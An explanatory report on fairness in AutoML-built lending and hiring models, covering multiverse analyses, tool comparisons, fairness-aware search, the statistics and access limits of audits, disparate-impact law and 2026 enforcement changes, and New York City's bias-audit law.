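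The fairness scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19, with more accurate models slightly less fair), and many models with similar performance had very different fairness scores. The way the researchers split the data accounted for 37.5% of the variation, the cut-off for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. The strictest cut-off produced the least fair models when the split was balanced by outcome, but the fairest models on average with any other split. An auditor therefore could not judge the cut-off without knowing how the data was split.

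The full range from 0 to 1 probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The smallest racial group makes up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate calculated from a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100%. The measure is the widest gap between any two groups, so one such rate can inflate it. Weerts and colleagues warn that such measures can exaggerate disparities when groups are small. Small groups may also explain why the split matters so much, since it affects how many of their members end up in the test set. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone scores 0, the best possible score, even though it is useless.

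In a second analysis, Simson and colleagues changed only how they tested the models. They compared all racial groups separately, or white people with everyone else. They kept certain groups in the test data or removed them, and they tested on everyone or on a subset such as residents of Los Angeles. This gave 28 ways of evaluating each model. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the standard test and a perfect 0 under another. The researchers call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking".

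The two analyses have different implications for an auditor. If a lender reports that its model has an equalized odds difference of 0.05, the number means little unless the lender also discloses which groups it compared, whom it tested and what cut-off it used. An auditor who has suitable data and can run the model can avoid this problem by redoing the evaluation. Hidden design choices are harder to deal with, because the auditor can measure a gap without knowing how the platform split or encoded the data, but cannot trace the gap to one of those choices or work out which change might reduce it. AutoML platforms usually make several of the nine decisions themselves, including the split, the encoding and the type of model.

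A multiverse analysis can take little computation. When the researchers used a random 1% of the universes, about 600 models, their estimates of which decisions mattered were almost identical to those from the full set. An auditor with the training data and the pipeline code could probably do the same, but one without the code would have to guess the platform's options.

The study did not test an AutoML platform. The researchers used one dataset, trained each model with its default hyperparameters, and included some practices they strongly discourage, such as dropping minorities from the test data. They claim that decisions like these can matter, but not that the same ones will matter elsewhere.

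### Hiring data and eight tools

The broadest comparison of AutoML products is *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis in business administration completed in October 2025 and posted online in August 2026. Narayanan examined eight tools from the point of view of someone without data science training who wants to build a model for human resources. Four have graphical interfaces (DataRobot, Dataiku, RapidMiner and H2O's AutoML Studio), and four are open-source code libraries (AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and H2O's Python library). Google's and IBM's platforms were on his longer list but not among the eight.

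He first audited the interfaces for features that help users find, understand or correct bias, such as warnings, charts comparing groups and ways to override a decision. DataRobot had 85% of the features, Dataiku 70%, RapidMiner 23%, H2O's Studio 19%, and the code libraries about 5% on average. Across all eight tools, he counted 173 features as present, 211 as partly present and 256 as missing. Those counts are 27%, 33% and 40% of the total, although the thesis gives 29%, 35% and 36%.

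DataRobot's high score seems inconsistent with his 2023 check of four tools, which recorded no fairness measures in DataRobot. The product may have improved since then, but the thesis also cites DataRobot material from 2022 that advertises bias testing, so the 2023 check may have missed it.

Next, he ran the tools on six datasets about employees and job applicants and calculated group fairness measures for the resulting models. H2O's Studio failed to build any models, which left seven tools. Three of the datasets concern recruitment, and the others cover promotion, job satisfaction and staff turnover. The largest gaps appeared in a recruitment dataset from Utrecht with 4,000 applicants, which records gender as male, female or other:

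| Tool | Type | Gap in selection rates | Gap in selection of qualified applicants | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | Open source | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.148 |
| FLAML | Open source | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| PyCaret | Open source | 0.116 | 0.226 | 0.319 |
| H2O library | Open source | 0.202 | 0.331 | 0.479 |
| RapidMiner | Commercial | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| DataRobot | Commercial | 0.209 | 0.823 | 0.948 |
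| Dataiku | Commercial | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.107 |

DataRobot, which had the most fairness features, produced by far the largest gap. Narayanan reports that its model selected nobody whose gender was recorded as "other". If the test set contained only a few such people, a few decisions could have produced that result. Judging by a worked example in the thesis, the last column adds the gap among qualified applicants to the gap among unqualified ones, whereas Simson and colleagues used the larger of the two. The two studies' figures are therefore not comparable.

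DataRobot's result is consistent with its features. Narayanan uploaded the data, ran the automatic search and then calculated the measures with a separate open-source package. He says DataRobot's safeguards depend on the user, who has to name the protected attribute and set a threshold. A customer who skips those steps gets a model from an ordinary search. According to Narayanan, none of the tools warned him about the most unequal models.

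The promotion dataset shows why one fairness measure is not enough. RapidMiner's model selected men and women for promotion at almost the same overall rate, with a gap of 0.005. But among employees the data labeled as deserving promotion, it selected about 13% of the men and 29% of the women.

The thesis is much weaker as a ranking of tools. On a dataset of 215 students, Narayanan describes the predictions of FLAML, PyCaret, H2O's library and Dataiku as perfect. A perfect model's gap in selection rates must equal the true gap among the people it is tested on. The four reported gaps run from 0.053 to 0.159, so the tools cannot all have been tested on the same people. The perfect scores are also suspicious because the salary column is blank for 31.16% of the students, exactly the share who did not get a job. If that column stayed in the table, the tools could have predicted who got a job from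 whether a salary was listed.

The thesis also labels RapidMiner fair on this dataset, with an equalized odds difference of 0.247, although its own limit for "fair" is 0.10. On another recruitment dataset, it describes Dataiku's model both as predicting perfectly and as rejecting everybody. The job satisfaction test compares city workers with suburban ones, a distinction that discrimination law does not normally cover. The results tables give one value per tool and dataset, without a margin of error. They do support the limited conclusion that the same tool could produce small gaps on one dataset and large ones on another, so a customer cannot infer from a product's name or feature list that a particular model is fair.

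### Giving the search a fairness term

A data scientist who tunes a model by hand for accuracy alone can overlook candidate D as easily as a platform can. Automation might even help, because software can train and compare hundreds of models on several measures in the time it takes a person to tune a few. Weerts and colleagues make this case, arguing that a fairer model built for one problem seldom suits another, but that the process of searching for one carries over. A platform could also build in sound testing procedures that many customers would not know to use.

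In 2021, Perrone and colleagues tuned standard algorithms under a fairness constraint and found that they did as well as or better than algorithms designed specifically to be fair. The same year, Cruz and colleagues found that a search aimed at fairness could improve it with a small loss in performance.

The lender's four candidates show what constrained and multi-objective optimisation would do in practice. A constraint sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the gap:

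$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} L(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{DPD}(p) \le \varepsilon$$

With accuracy as the measure of performance, a limit of 0.10 selects model B and a limit of 0.05 selects model D. The lender gets a single model and a rule that is easy to explain, but has to choose the limit in advance. If it later wants a stricter limit, it may have to run the whole search again.

With fairness as a second objective, the search returns the Pareto set, here A, B and D. It excludes C because A is both more accurate and more equal. Weerts and colleagues consider the full set more useful than a single answer, since people often revise their idea of what is fair once they see the trade-offs.

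A weighted sum combines the two objectives into one score, which the search minimises:

$$S(p) = \alpha \cdot \text{error}(p) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{gap}(p)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, A scores 0.8 × 0.236 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.221 and D scores 0.8 × 0.242 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.202, so D wins with the lower score. A wins only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.95. The choice between them therefore depends on a setting that few customers would recognise as a decision about discrimination.

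Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, tested a weighted sum with $\alpha$ at 0.8 in their own AutoML framework, which searches over complete pipelines and also selects the rows and columns to train on. They ran it with and without the fairness term on a credit-card dataset, the records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and the Adult dataset. Each search had a 30-minute limit, and each version produced 150 models per dataset, which they then tested on data held back from the search.

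They summarise the result as a 14.5% improvement in fairness for a 9.4% loss in predictive performance, with 35.7% less data. The first two percentages are averages of relative changes in several measures, so they do not mean that the gap between groups shrank by 14.5 points or that the models got 9.4% more decisions wrong. The results also differ greatly between datasets, which the averages do not show. In the table below, a minus sign is an improvement in the first three columns and a loss in the last two. ABROCA measures how differently a model performs for two groups across all possible cut-offs. The Matthews correlation measures how well predictions match outcomes.

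| Dataset | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | ABROCA | Matthews correlation | Share of positive cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4.2% | −1.4% | +7.6% | −3.8% | −4.9% |
| Credit card | −30.3% | −25.6% | −3.8% | −20.4% | −28.6% |
| Bank marketing | −28.5% | −13.3% | +5.1% | −11.8% | −19.0% |

On Adult, the fairness term reduced the equalized odds difference only from 0.99 to 0.97, which is still close to the worst possible score. The high scores may partly reflect very small groups, because the researchers compared every combination of age, race and sex. On the credit-card data, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.49 to 0.34. However, the share of defaulting customers that the models identified also fell, from 37% to 26%, so a lender might reasonably reject the fairer models.

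The headline averages are also hard to reproduce. Simões and Correia describe them as averages of the percentage changes across all the fairness and performance measures. A plain average of the changes they report gives a fairness improvement of about 10.5% and a performance loss of about 11.5%, so the loss is larger than the improvement, the reverse of the headline result. The direction of the main result is still clear, since demographic parity and equalized odds improved on all three datasets and every measure of performance fell.

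The 35.7% refers to the rows and columns the framework kept for training, compared with the version without a fairness term. On the bank data, for example, the share of rows it used fell from 72% to 45%. The lender would still have to collect all the data first. The fairness-aware version also chose simple models such as logistic regression more often, which would make an auditor's work easier, but the auditor would also have to ask which rows the software discarded. The smallest groups kept roughly their original share of the data, so there is no sign that the framework simply discarded minorities.

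### Where optimisation stops helping

A fairness term can only act on what the data and the chosen measure capture. Weerts and colleagues give the example of models that use arrest records to predict crime. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, the records misstate who offended, and nothing in the data reveals this. A search for equalized odds would then equalise error rates measured against incorrect labels.

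Even with good data, a search can satisfy a fairness measure without helping anyone. An employer can equalise the rates at which it interviews men and women by inviting the least qualified women, who will fail at the next stage. A lender can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the group it used to treat better. Weerts and colleagues think that a search that also rewards accuracy is unlikely to select such extreme solutions, but that milder versions could be hard to spot.

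They also worry that customers may examine a model from a "fairness-aware" platform less carefully than one built by hand. The label might also discourage customers from collecting better data or changing what happens after a prediction. For instance, a court could reduce the harm of a mistaken prediction of reoffending by sending the defendant to a community programme instead of jail.

Weerts and colleagues' criticism of benchmarks applies to most of the experiments described above. Researchers test fairness methods on a few public datasets, often choosing them because they are available. Weerts and colleagues single out COMPAS because a better score on it cannot be tied to any improvement in criminal justice, and they refuse to endorse existing benchmarks as evidence of progress in fairness. Simson and colleagues avoided the Adult dataset partly because its $50,000 income threshold is arbitrary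 and strongly affects accuracy for some groups. The Azure experiment and the 2026 study can still show how a search behaves when its objective changes, but they are poor evidence of how much discrimination a real lender or employer would cause or prevent.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, although AutoML can help the people working on it. The experiments are consistent with this conclusion. Simões and Correia's software could search for a smaller gap, but somebody had to choose the groups, the three measures and the weight of 0.8. On the credit-card data, somebody would also have to decide whether the result was worth having.

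### The objective and the secrecy

None of these experiments measured the harm done by secrecy. Lewicki and colleagues could find fairer candidates because Azure let them inspect the models it had rejected. Their result came from a search that ignored groups, and the same would happen on an open-source platform. The open-source libraries Narayanan tested also produced large gaps on the Utrecht data, where H2O's library and PyCaret did worse than the commercial platforms RapidMiner and Dataiku. IBM's AutoAI can include a fairness term although it is proprietary.

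Secrecy limits what an auditor can learn after the search is over. If the lender used open software and kept its records, an auditor could rerun all four candidates, find D and ask why the lender chose A. If a vendor returned only A, the gap would be just as large, but neither the lender nor the auditor would know that D had existed. Google's service gave customers only the final model when Lewicki and colleagues wrote, though its log now records the settings and scores of the other candidates.

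## What an auditor can establish from a model's outputs alone

An auditor who can only send applications to the lender's hosted model and read its outputs can still measure how differently it treats two groups. The result describes the model the lender uses. Neither the training code nor the loan table alone could provide that. The result's reliability depends on how many people the auditor tests and how closely they resemble the lender's applicants.

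### How many applicants an audit needs

In the earlier example, the lender approved 40% of one group and 28% of the other, a gap of 0.12. Next month's applicants would produce slightly different rates even if the model stayed the same. The standard error measures how much such a gap varies by chance:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two approval rates, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of people tested. The observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The last column of the table uses a similar approximation for the impact ratio.

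| People tested per group | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.047 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.64 to 0.76 |

With 200 people per group, the auditor can be fairly confident that the model favours one group, but cannot say whether the gap is slight or severe. The impact ratio could be above or below the 0.80 guideline. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many people.

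Small groups are the hardest to test. If the auditor has 2,000 applicants from the larger group but only 50 from the smaller one, the interval for the same gap of 0.12 runs from about −0.01 to 0.25, so there may be no gap. Testing more people from the larger group would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

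An auditor with uncertain results must still decide what to report. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines whether the auditor must prove a violation or the company must prove compliance. Suppose the standard allows a gap of up to 0.05. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, a measured gap of 0.12 among 200 people per group is not quite enough to reject that presumption at the usual 5% level, so the lender passes. If the lender has to prove that it complies, it fails on the same data. If the same gap were measured among 2,000 people per group, the lender would fail under either presumption. Cen and Alur point out that a presumption of compliance gives companies a reason to hand over as little data as possible. New York's audit law does not specify which presumption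 applies.

### Missing groups, the wrong applicants and a changed model

A larger sample does not correct wrong information about the people in it. The model returns a probability of default, not the applicant's race or sex, so somebody has to supply those. An auditor might guess race from names and postcodes. If the two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for a random fifth of each, the auditor would measure a gap of 0.12 as 0.072, because a fifth of the people in each guessed group belong to the other one. If the errors are related to the model's inputs, as they may be when the guess and the model both rely on postcode, the estimate could be too high or too low.

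Public data on workers' race and sex may also become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers with at least 100 staff count their workers by sex, race and type of job, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The reports give outsiders a rough picture of whom a company employs, but they cannot fill the gaps in an auditor's table because they do not identify individual applicants.

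The choice of test applicants can determine whether an auditor finds a gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of people with high incomes and 20% of people with low incomes, regardless of group. If half of the real applicants in one group have high incomes, compared with a fifth in the other, the approval rates are 40% and 28%, as before. An auditor who invents test applicants and gives both groups the same spread of incomes will find no gap. Both measurements are correct, but the first describes outcomes for the people who apply and the second describes how the model treats people with equal incomes. An auditor who reports only one of them has to state which it is.

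An audit also covers only the version of the model that the auditor queried. If the lender retrains it on newer loans or moves the cut-off, the old result no longer describes the lender's decisions, and the auditor might not hear about the change. Resubmitting a fixed set of applications every month would reveal many such changes, but it could miss one that affected only applicants unlike those in the set.

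### The dispute over how much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so failures that ordinary test cases miss may stay hidden. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. When a test does find a problem, the outputs are little help in fixing it. Model access lets an auditor study the parts of a system separately, and supporting records help trace a problem to the data or to a human decision. Google took the opposite position when it lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, according to Casper and colleagues. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

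Much of their technical evidence comes from image classifiers and large language models. For example, they describe attacks that use gradients, which show how small changes inside a network alter its output, and further training that reveals a model's hidden harmful abilities. A boosted-tree model that scores loans from a dozen columns has no such abilities, and its output changes in steps, so gradients are of little use. These advantages of model access matter less for the lender. The argument for supporting records applies fully to the lender, because decisions about the target column and the blank incomes were made before any model existed.

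Cen and Alur defend query access as the minimum that every auditor should have. The alternatives they consider are access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned parameters). None of these determines how the finished model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models, as with Azure's partly random search. Querying the model also protects trade secrets, works for any type of model, and lets an auditor test hypothetical applicants before the lender turns anyone down. Cen and Alur add that people can misstate how they would judge an application when they know an auditor is watching, whereas anyone can run software repeatedly and record the results.

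Cen and Alur do not consider query access sufficient for every purpose. An auditor cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and outputs may not help someone who wants to challenge a decision. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that examining the training procedure earlier might have made Facebook justify the weights or drop them.

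The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. If a law concerns only selection rates, they doubt that an auditor needs more than the ability to query the system with a suitable set of applicants. But they are too confident when they describe the results of query-based audits as guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, since they later list that guarantee among the problems still to solve. The outputs a known auditor receives may differ from those ordinary users receive.

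### What each kind of access would answer about the lender's model

| Question | Query access | Model access | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap? | Yes, with suitable applicants whose groups are known | Yes, on the same condition | Only if they include past decisions and applicants' groups |
| Does postcode affect the score? | Yes | Yes, and where it enters the model | They show whether the platform used the column |
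| Does postcode stand in for race? | Only with outside data on who lives where | Only with the same outside data | Yes, if the training table can be linked to race |
| What caused the gap? | In part | In part | Often |
| Would another cut-off narrow it? | Yes, if the service returns probabilities | Yes | Only if somebody saved the scores |
| Could another model do as well with a smaller gap? | Rarely | Rarely | Often, with the training data or the rejected candidates |

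Queries can provide some evidence about causes. The postcode test described earlier can help an auditor find a proxy variable, meaning a column that stands in for a protected attribute. If changing the postcode changes the predicted risk, the auditor can use census data to check how closely postcodes track race. The test can also miss a proxy, because changing the postcode alone may barely affect the score if occupation and bank branch contain much of the same information as the postcode.

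The auditor can learn about data preparation in the same way. If an application with a blank income gets the same score as otherwise identical ones with incomes around $42,000, the platform probably filled the blank with a figure in that range. Azure requires customers to submit even excluded columns with each request, so the auditor can also change "male" to "female" in an excluded column. The score should stay the same, which would confirm that the model ignores the column, but the model could still infer sex from occupation.

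An auditor cannot identify other causes by querying the model, such as that most of the blank incomes in the training table belonged to workers paid in cash, or that one branch recorded fewer defaults because it gave late payers an extension. Access to the model itself would not help either, since a tree's parameters show where it splits on income but not how the income column was produced. The auditor needs the lender's records to find these causes.

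An auditor with only query access can test some remedies. If the service returns probabilities, the auditor can recalculate the approval rates at cut-offs of 6%, 8% and 10% and see which gives the smallest gap between groups. Whether the lender could afford a different cut-off depends on what each default costs and how many good borrowers the lender would lose. The auditor can't evaluate a new model this way, because the final model's outputs don't show how accurate a model the auditor has never seen would be.

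### What feature-importance scores leave out

Vendors often supply a list of the features that most affect a model's predictions, and it is tempting to read such a list as an explanation of the gap between groups. It usually isn't one. Shapley values, which Databricks' notebooks could calculate, split each prediction $f(x)$ into an average prediction $\phi_0$ and a contribution $\phi_j(x)$ from each feature:

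$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

The usual ranking averages the size of each contribution over all applicants and ignores whether it raised or lowered the score. Suppose income moves each applicant's predicted risk by 3 percentage points, up or down, with the same average effect in both groups. Suppose also that postcode moves it by 1 point, always down for one group and up for the other. Postcode then creates a 2-point difference between the groups' average predicted risk and income creates none, yet income comes top of the ranking and postcode well below it.

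An auditor who gets the contributions for each applicant, and knows their groups, can do better. Averaging the formula within each group and subtracting gives

$$\bar f_b - \bar f_a = \sum_j \big(\bar\phi_{j,b} - \bar\phi_{j,a}\big)$$

so the difference in average scores splits exactly into one part per feature. This is useful evidence, but it explains scores, and the lender's decisions also depend on the cut-off. When two features overlap, as postcode and branch do, different ways of calculating the values can divide the credit between them differently. A feature can also contribute to a prediction without causing the outcome, so the breakdown would not show that moving house changes anyone's chance of repaying.

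Casper and colleagues are more critical of explanations that rely on outputs alone. They cite research showing that many of these techniques fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and that someone who wants to disguise a harmful decision can make the explanation misleading. They ran no new tests, and none of the research they cite specifically concerns the scores AutoML vendors provide. The research still gives an auditor good reason to calculate explanations independently where possible, and to check them by changing the inputs and seeing how the score responds.

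### Many models with the same accuracy

The search for a better model depends on model multiplicity, which means that a single dataset can produce many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions for particular people. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain that some of these models will treat groups more equally than others, so a company chooses between them, even if it doesn't realize it. The fairer candidates that Lewicki and colleagues found ranked below Azure's top model are an example.

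US law has had a use for such alternatives since long before machine learning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can discriminate without intending to. Courts have since divided the resulting disparate impact cases into three steps:

1. The plaintiff, the person who sues, shows that an apparently neutral practice affects one protected group much more heavily than another.
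2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

The lender's impact ratio of 0.70 would be evidence for the first step, and an auditor could calculate it from past decisions or by querying the model. At the second step, the lender would show that its model predicts default reasonably well. The plaintiff would then have to produce an alternative like candidate D from the earlier example, which was almost as accurate as the recommended model and had a quarter of the gap, but the plaintiff has never seen candidate D.

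*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a plaintiff can be unable to proceed at this point. Most people can't afford the computing power needed to train a rival to a large modern system. If the plaintiff requests the training data or the model itself, the defendant can claim it is a trade secret, and the judge may agree.

Emily Black and colleagues have proposed that companies should instead have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. AutoML would make this duty easier to fulfil, because the platform already trains dozens of candidate models. But Cen and colleagues note that employers may hesitate to change a selection procedure to reduce a disparity, for fear of lawsuits from people who would have done better under the old one. Cen and colleagues also think plaintiffs should be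 able to check whether an alternative exists without trusting a company's own search.

### The limits of finding a better model

Laufer and colleagues asked what a court could reasonably expect from such a search. They first show that good results on existing data cannot prove that an alternative is better. A rule that approves everyone in the lender's old table who repaid, and everyone who has applied since, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new applicants, but no lender could use it. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants as the lender's model and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to consider, among other things, how complicated the alternative is, because complicated models are more likely to fit quirks of the data that will not recur.

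A company might reply that any reduction in the gap must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is mathematically true. They define a model's utility as the share of good borrowers it approves minus $\lambda$ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where $\lambda$ reflects how costly bad loans are. If a share $BR_1$ of group 1 would repay, and a smaller share $BR_2$ of group 2, a rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

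$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\; \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 40% and 28% would repay, and $\lambda$ is 1. That makes 680 good borrowers and 1,320 bad ones. A perfect model would have a gap of 0.12. The way to close it with the least loss of utility is to approve 120 bad borrowers from the second group, which lowers utility by 120/1,320, or about 0.09, so $U^*$ is 0.91. A model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones has a utility of only 0.80, well below the point where a trade-off becomes unavoidable. The lender could not claim that a fairer rule is mathematically impossible. But this calculation assumes perfect advance knowledge of who will repay, so it does not show that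 anyone could train such a rule.

Computation also limits the search for less discriminatory models. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, even with complete information about the population. They also prove that a company with that information can efficiently get very close to the best solution, so the difficulty of finding the fairest model does little to excuse a company that misses a much fairer one.

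Their experiments tested a simple search on the Adult and German Credit datasets. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested that version on another. On Adult, the gap shrank for every type of model, by between 0.006 and 0.045. Utility rose slightly for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression. On German Credit, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

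The German Credit result supports the earlier caution about the Azure experiment, whose largest discrepancy was on the same small dataset. The two findings are compatible because the Azure experiment compared different types of model, whereas Laufer and colleagues varied one type at a time.

An auditor who obtains a search log should be equally cautious. On Adult, the model that looked fairest during the search was also the fairest on new data between 30% and 73% of the time. On German Credit, the figure was less than 2%, barely better than picking one of the 100 models at random. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Some scholars have suggested punishing companies for this, but Laufer and colleagues warn against it. If the lender could see at the time that candidate D had a much smaller gap, the log is strong evidence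 against the lender. The log is much weaker evidence if the difference appeared only among later applicants, though that difference may still be a good reason to switch models.

### Estimating alternatives without the model

Cen and colleagues propose a way for a plaintiff to argue that a better model exists without training it. They estimate the Pareto frontier, which here means the lowest loss that a model can achieve at each size of gap. If the contested model lies far from this frontier, a model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap should exist. Their formula for the frontier is roughly

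$$L(\Delta) = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + h(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap, $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of training examples. The function $h$ has three more constants and determines the curve's shape. Larger models and more data lower the curve without changing that shape, so a plaintiff can learn the shape from small models.

The plaintiff trains a series of small models, each with a different penalty for inequality, and fits the seven constants to the results. In principle, seven good models are enough. The plaintiff then enters the size of the defendant's model and dataset to predict the frontier for models of that scale. Suppose the defendant's model has a loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.12, and the predicted frontier reaches a loss of 0.30 at a gap of 0.05. The plaintiff could argue that the defendant could have reduced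 the gap by 0.07 without losing accuracy.

The method needs test data, a small sample of the training data and estimates of $N$ and $D$, so query access alone would not be enough. The defendant would have to provide most of this, though it is much less than a copy of the model.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on simulated data, with 10,000 records and 20 features, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The predicted curves matched the results well. The researchers call the method conservative because the models a plaintiff finds will rarely be the best possible ones, so the true frontier probably leaves more room for improvement. But several sets of constants fitted the same results, and the researchers suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve that lies below all the trained models. A lower curve makes the defendant's model look worse, so an error in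 fitting it could favour the plaintiff. The researchers also don't know whether courts would accept the estimate as proof, although they think it could at least support a request for more data.

For a typical AutoML model, the plaintiff may not need this method. Cen and colleagues designed it for large neural networks, and an ensemble of boosted trees has no obvious equivalent of $N$. A table of 60,000 loans is also small enough for an expert to train comparable models directly on an ordinary computer. The difficulty would be getting the table from the lender.

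### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The legal value of a less discriminatory alternative depends on who still enforces disparate impact. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the "effects test" that its credit regulation had included since 1977, and the rule took effect in July. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

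These agencies cannot repeal the underlying statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. Lending law is less certain because the credit statute does not spell out an effects test. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the regulator's new reading. Civil rights and community groups filed the second suit against the rule in October, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, so courts will have the chance to decide.

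If the new reading stands, a borrower with a federal credit claim will generally have to show that the lender treated people differently because of a protected attribute. Query access would help if the model used that attribute directly, but it would help much less in proving that somebody chose a proxy on purpose, which would take emails, design documents or testimony. Supporting records would therefore matter more in cases where a gap in approval rates used to be enough to begin arguing discrimination.

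States are trying to make up for some of the federal retreat from enforcement. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported the same month that California's legislature had passed a bill that would allow stronger state enforcement in lending and housing.

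## Bias-audit laws and court cases involving vendor-hosted models

Most of the laws and court cases on AI bias concern models that a vendor builds and hosts for many customers, such as software that scores job applications for hundreds of employers. AutoML customers, by contrast, supply the training data and get a model of their own. They therefore hold evidence that users of a ready-made tool lack, and the law is more likely to treat them as the model's maker.

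### What New York City requires of employers

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

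Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratio compares selection rates. If it scores them, the ratio compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 satisfies it by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

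The scoring rate can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose a model scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 130 of them are men and 70 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, which the required calculation would not show.

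A tool falls under the law only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this depends on how an employer uses the tool, so two employers with the same model can reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Employers decide this themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Cen and Alur add that the law does not specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

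### Whose data the auditor may use

Auditors normally use records of the employer's own past use of the tool. Armstrong Teasdale's *NYC Publishes Final Rule on Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* sets out the exceptions. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' records if it contributed its own, or if it has never used such a tool before. When there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must explain why.

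New York City's bias-audit rules give an example in which a vendor pools several employers' records. The vendor's tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. It selected 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. An employer could publish these figures even if its own applicants made up a tiny part of the total.

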